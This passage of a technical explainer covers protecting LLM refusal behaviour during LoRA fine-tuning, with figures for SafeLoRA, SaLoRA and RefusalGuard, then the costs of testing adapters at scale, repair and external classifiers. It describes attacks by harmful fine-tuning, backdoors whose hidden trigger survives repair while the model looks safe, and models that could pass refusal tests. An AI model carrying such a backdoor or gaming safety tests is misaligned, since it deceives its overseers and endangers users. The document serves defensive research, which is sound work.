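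SafeLoRA needs little enough computation that a provider can apply it to every adapter. It computes C once for each base model, and the corrected adapter keeps its rank because C(BA) = (CB)A. A customer can use it too if the pretrained weights are public. Li, Si and colleagues (2025) object in *SaLoRA* that these weights are sometimes not public and that SafeLoRA's results depend on its settings. Hsu and colleagues partly answer the first objection, since SafeLoRA worked almost as well when they replaced the pretrained model with a copy of the chat model that they had deliberately made unsafe. *CSULoRA* (2026) also starts from V but weakens the less safety-aligned directions gradually instead of removing them.

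### Protecting refusal during training

SaLoRA decides which directions to protect before training begins. Li, Si and colleagues ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the model and recorded each matrix's outputs. If the columns of U are the strongest directions in those outputs, the adapted matrix computes

$$W'x=Wx+(I-UU^{\top})BAx.$$

The term in parentheses stays fixed and removes any part of the adapter's correction that lies along the protected directions. The rank-1 adapter in the earlier example, which reversed a matrix's output along one direction u, would have no effect if u were protected.

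The extra term makes training harder, so SaLoRA also sets the starting values of A and B using a sample of the customer's data. It adds a little preparation for each adapter and needs no pretrained weights.

The survey by Li and colleagues provides an independent test, with 100 harmful requests per model.

| Share of harmful requests refused | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | 100% |
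| Harmless data, plain LoRA | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless data, SaLoRA | 99% | 99% |
| 5% harmful data, plain LoRA | 4% | 6% |
| 5% harmful data, SaLoRA | 16% | 12% |

The 99% figures are little evidence that SaLoRA protects safety behaviour, because plain LoRA did no real damage in this test. With harmful data, attacks still succeeded 84% and 88% of the time against SaLoRA, compared with 96% and 94% against plain LoRA.

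One possible reason is that SaLoRA protects the signals that lead to refusal but does not stop the adapter from adding stronger signals for compliance, which is the pattern Guo and colleagues saw after harmless training.

*RefusalGuard* uses a penalty instead of a fixed barrier. It trains small edits to the model's intermediate activations, not LoRA matrices, and adds a term to the training objective:

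$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde h-h)\rVert^2\right].$$

Here h is an activation before the edit, $\tilde h$ is the same activation after it, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ picks out the part along a few directions linked to refusal. A larger λ penalizes changes along those directions more heavily, without restricting changes along other directions.

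After training on ten harmful examples, models with this penalty answered at most 3% of harmful requests in the two main tests, while plain LoRA models answered at least 67%. But they scored 9 to 10 percentage points lower than the plain LoRA models in mathematics. After harmless training on mathematics, medicine or general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 3.5–5.5% of harmful requests with the penalty and 33–39.5% with plain LoRA. Its task accuracy was only about 2 points lower with the penalty.

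These results are much stronger than SaLoRA's, but the two methods were tested differently. *RefusalGuard* used ten harmful examples and the survey used 250. The harmless-data results also depend on a LoRA baseline far worse than the one Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured with the same model and mathematics data. An independent comparison on the same data would be more informative than either set of figures.

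The same paper gives the most direct evidence on whether limiting an update can improve safety at nearly equal task performance. It varied only λ, on Llama 3.1 8B:

| λ | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.20 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 74.9% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.10 removed most of the harmful answers and lowered the task score by less than one point. The last increase in λ lowered the score by 1.5 points and added little safety. A provider could choose λ once for each base model. Customers who run their own training could also choose λ, or set it to zero. A server built for LoRA may need different software to run this kind of edit.

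### Limits on rank and layers

There is much less reason to expect a low rank to protect refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) taught three reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that rank 1 was enough. An update that small can probably remove refusals as well.

Restricting which layers the adapter can change seems more promising, but the evidence conflicts on which layers to leave unchanged. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got the best results from training the middle layers. *RefusalGuard* measured five layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found the most disruption to refusal in the middle of the model, while Guo and colleagues traced the problem to the last layers. None of these experiments shows whether an adapter restricted in this way would learn a customer's task equally well.

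Vishnubhotla and colleagues came closest to testing the separate effects of an adapter's rank and the matrices it modifies. They trained adapters at ranks 16 and 64, on either two attention matrices or all the matrices in a layer. But they report the average or best result across these settings, so we can't tell how much each choice contributed.

### Testing a thousand adapters, or a million

Since no training method reliably preserves refusals, the company needs to test the finished adapters. If it uses 500 harmful prompts and an adapter's true rate of harmful replies is 5%, the measured rate will usually fall between 3% and 7%. The test can therefore detect a rise from 5% to 10%, but not to 6%.

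The cost depends on the number of adapters. This example assumes answers of 200 tokens at $1 per million tokens, and a classifier that reads 300 tokens per answer at $0.20 per million tokens. It also assumes that the classifier flags 5% of answers and that a person needs a minute to check each flagged answer.

| | 1,000 firm adapters | 1,000,000 personal adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500,000 | 500 million |
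| Tokens generated | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Cost of generating and classifying | $130 | $130,000 |
| Time on one A100 at Punica's speed | 27 hours | 3 years |
| Flagged answers | 25,000 | 25 million |
| Time to check them by hand | 417 hours | 417,000 hours |

The automatic part costs 13 cents per adapter, about 7% of the cost of training the employee's adapter in the earlier example. Human checking is the main constraint, because checking a million personal adapters would take more than 200 years of full-time work, and the company would have to repeat it after every monthly update. Relying on the classifier alone isn't a good alternative, because Llama Guard misjudged incoherent answers in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

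A shorter first test would reduce the work. The company could give every personal adapter 50 prompts and run the full test only on those that produce six or more harmful replies. An adapter with a true harmful-reply rate of 5% would have about a 4% chance of going on to the full test, and one with a rate of 20% would have about a 95% chance. If nearly all adapters have rates close to 5%, the total falls from 500 million replies to about 67 million, and the cost falls to about $17,000. The short test would often miss moderate damage, since an adapter with a rate of 10% would pass it about 60% of the time.

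The company should also test more thoroughly where a failure would affect more people. It could run the full test on every firm's adapter, which a thousand employees may use, and have a person read a sample of the answers. It should do the same for adapters trained elsewhere and adapters that send messages without human approval. It could fully test a random 10,000 of the remaining personal adapters. If one adapter in a thousand is unsafe, that sample would contain about ten unsafe adapters, enough to estimate how common the problem is, but the company still wouldn't know whether any particular adapter outside the sample is safe.

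The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. XSTest, one of the collections Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The company could use these to catch adapters that refuse too much. It should add requests phrased like real email tasks, and ordinary open-ended questions that could expose a misaligned model that passes refusal tests. It should also keep the prompts secret so that nobody can train an adapter to pass.

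Testing delays each update but doesn't change the adapter's quality. Customers who hold the weights can run the same test for a few cents, but whoever released the base model can't make them.

### Repairing an adapter that fails

An adapter that fails the safety test may need only a little more training. Training on the ten to fifty refusals that restored safety in experiments by Guo and colleagues would cost a few cents per adapter at the earlier example price. Repairing LoRA models that had been trained on 5,000 harmless examples changed their scores on three general benchmarks by only −0.1 to +2.0 percentage points. However, one fully fine-tuned model lost more than 10 points on reading questions, so the company should repeat both its quality test and its safety test after a repair.

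Repair is less dependable after a deliberate attack. Li and colleagues trained backdoors into several models and then gave each one 50 examples of refusals. With the hidden trigger present, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% for Qwen3-4B but rose from 82% to 88% for Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama model still refused every harmful request without the trigger, so a provider that didn't know the trigger would have approved it. If the company suspects tampering, it is safer to delete the adapter and train a new one on data it trusts.

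The company could also leave the employee's adapter unchanged and add a second one trained only to refuse harmful requests. The server would sum the two corrections, and at rank 1 the second would add almost no computation. Results from Xue and Mirzasoleiman seem to support this approach. Their small safety updates made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while preserving most of the models' ability in mathematics, science and programming.

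But when they tried the method on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, LoRA was no longer effective. They argue that safety training does less damage to an ability that uses many independent directions in the weights, as reasoning seems to, than to one that uses few. An email assistant is closer to the ordinary model. They also didn't combine a safety adapter with thousands of personal ones, so the company would have to test each pair. A customer who holds the files can leave the safety adapter out.

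### Classifiers outside the model

A classifier that checks requests and drafts is a separate model, so the assistant's adapters can't change it. The provider can run one classifier for all customers and block harmful requests before they reach the assistant, or harmful drafts before they reach the employee. Llama Guard 3, one such classifier, has 8 billion weights. If it processes 450 tokens for each of three million drafts a day, it costs about $270 a day at the earlier input price, or less than a hundredth of a cent per draft. The employee also has to wait for her whole draft to pass the check before she can see it.

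The classifier's false alarms reduce quality. If it wrongly blocks one draft in a thousand, users lose 3,000 legitimate drafts a day. Some would be about violence, illness or abuse, which law firms and hospitals have good reasons to write about.

A classifier evaluates individual texts, not the tendencies of the model that wrote them. It would pass a polite email that assures a client a faulty part is safe, because only someone who knew about the fault could see the harm. The company can still use the classifier to find bad adapters by counting the flagged drafts from each one. If a firm's adapter suddenly produces several times as many flagged drafts as before, it should go back for the full test. An employee who writes 90 drafts a month provides too few for a small change in the flagged count to be noticeable.

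If the employee's firm runs the adapter and an open base model on its own machines, it will not have a classifier unless it installs one.
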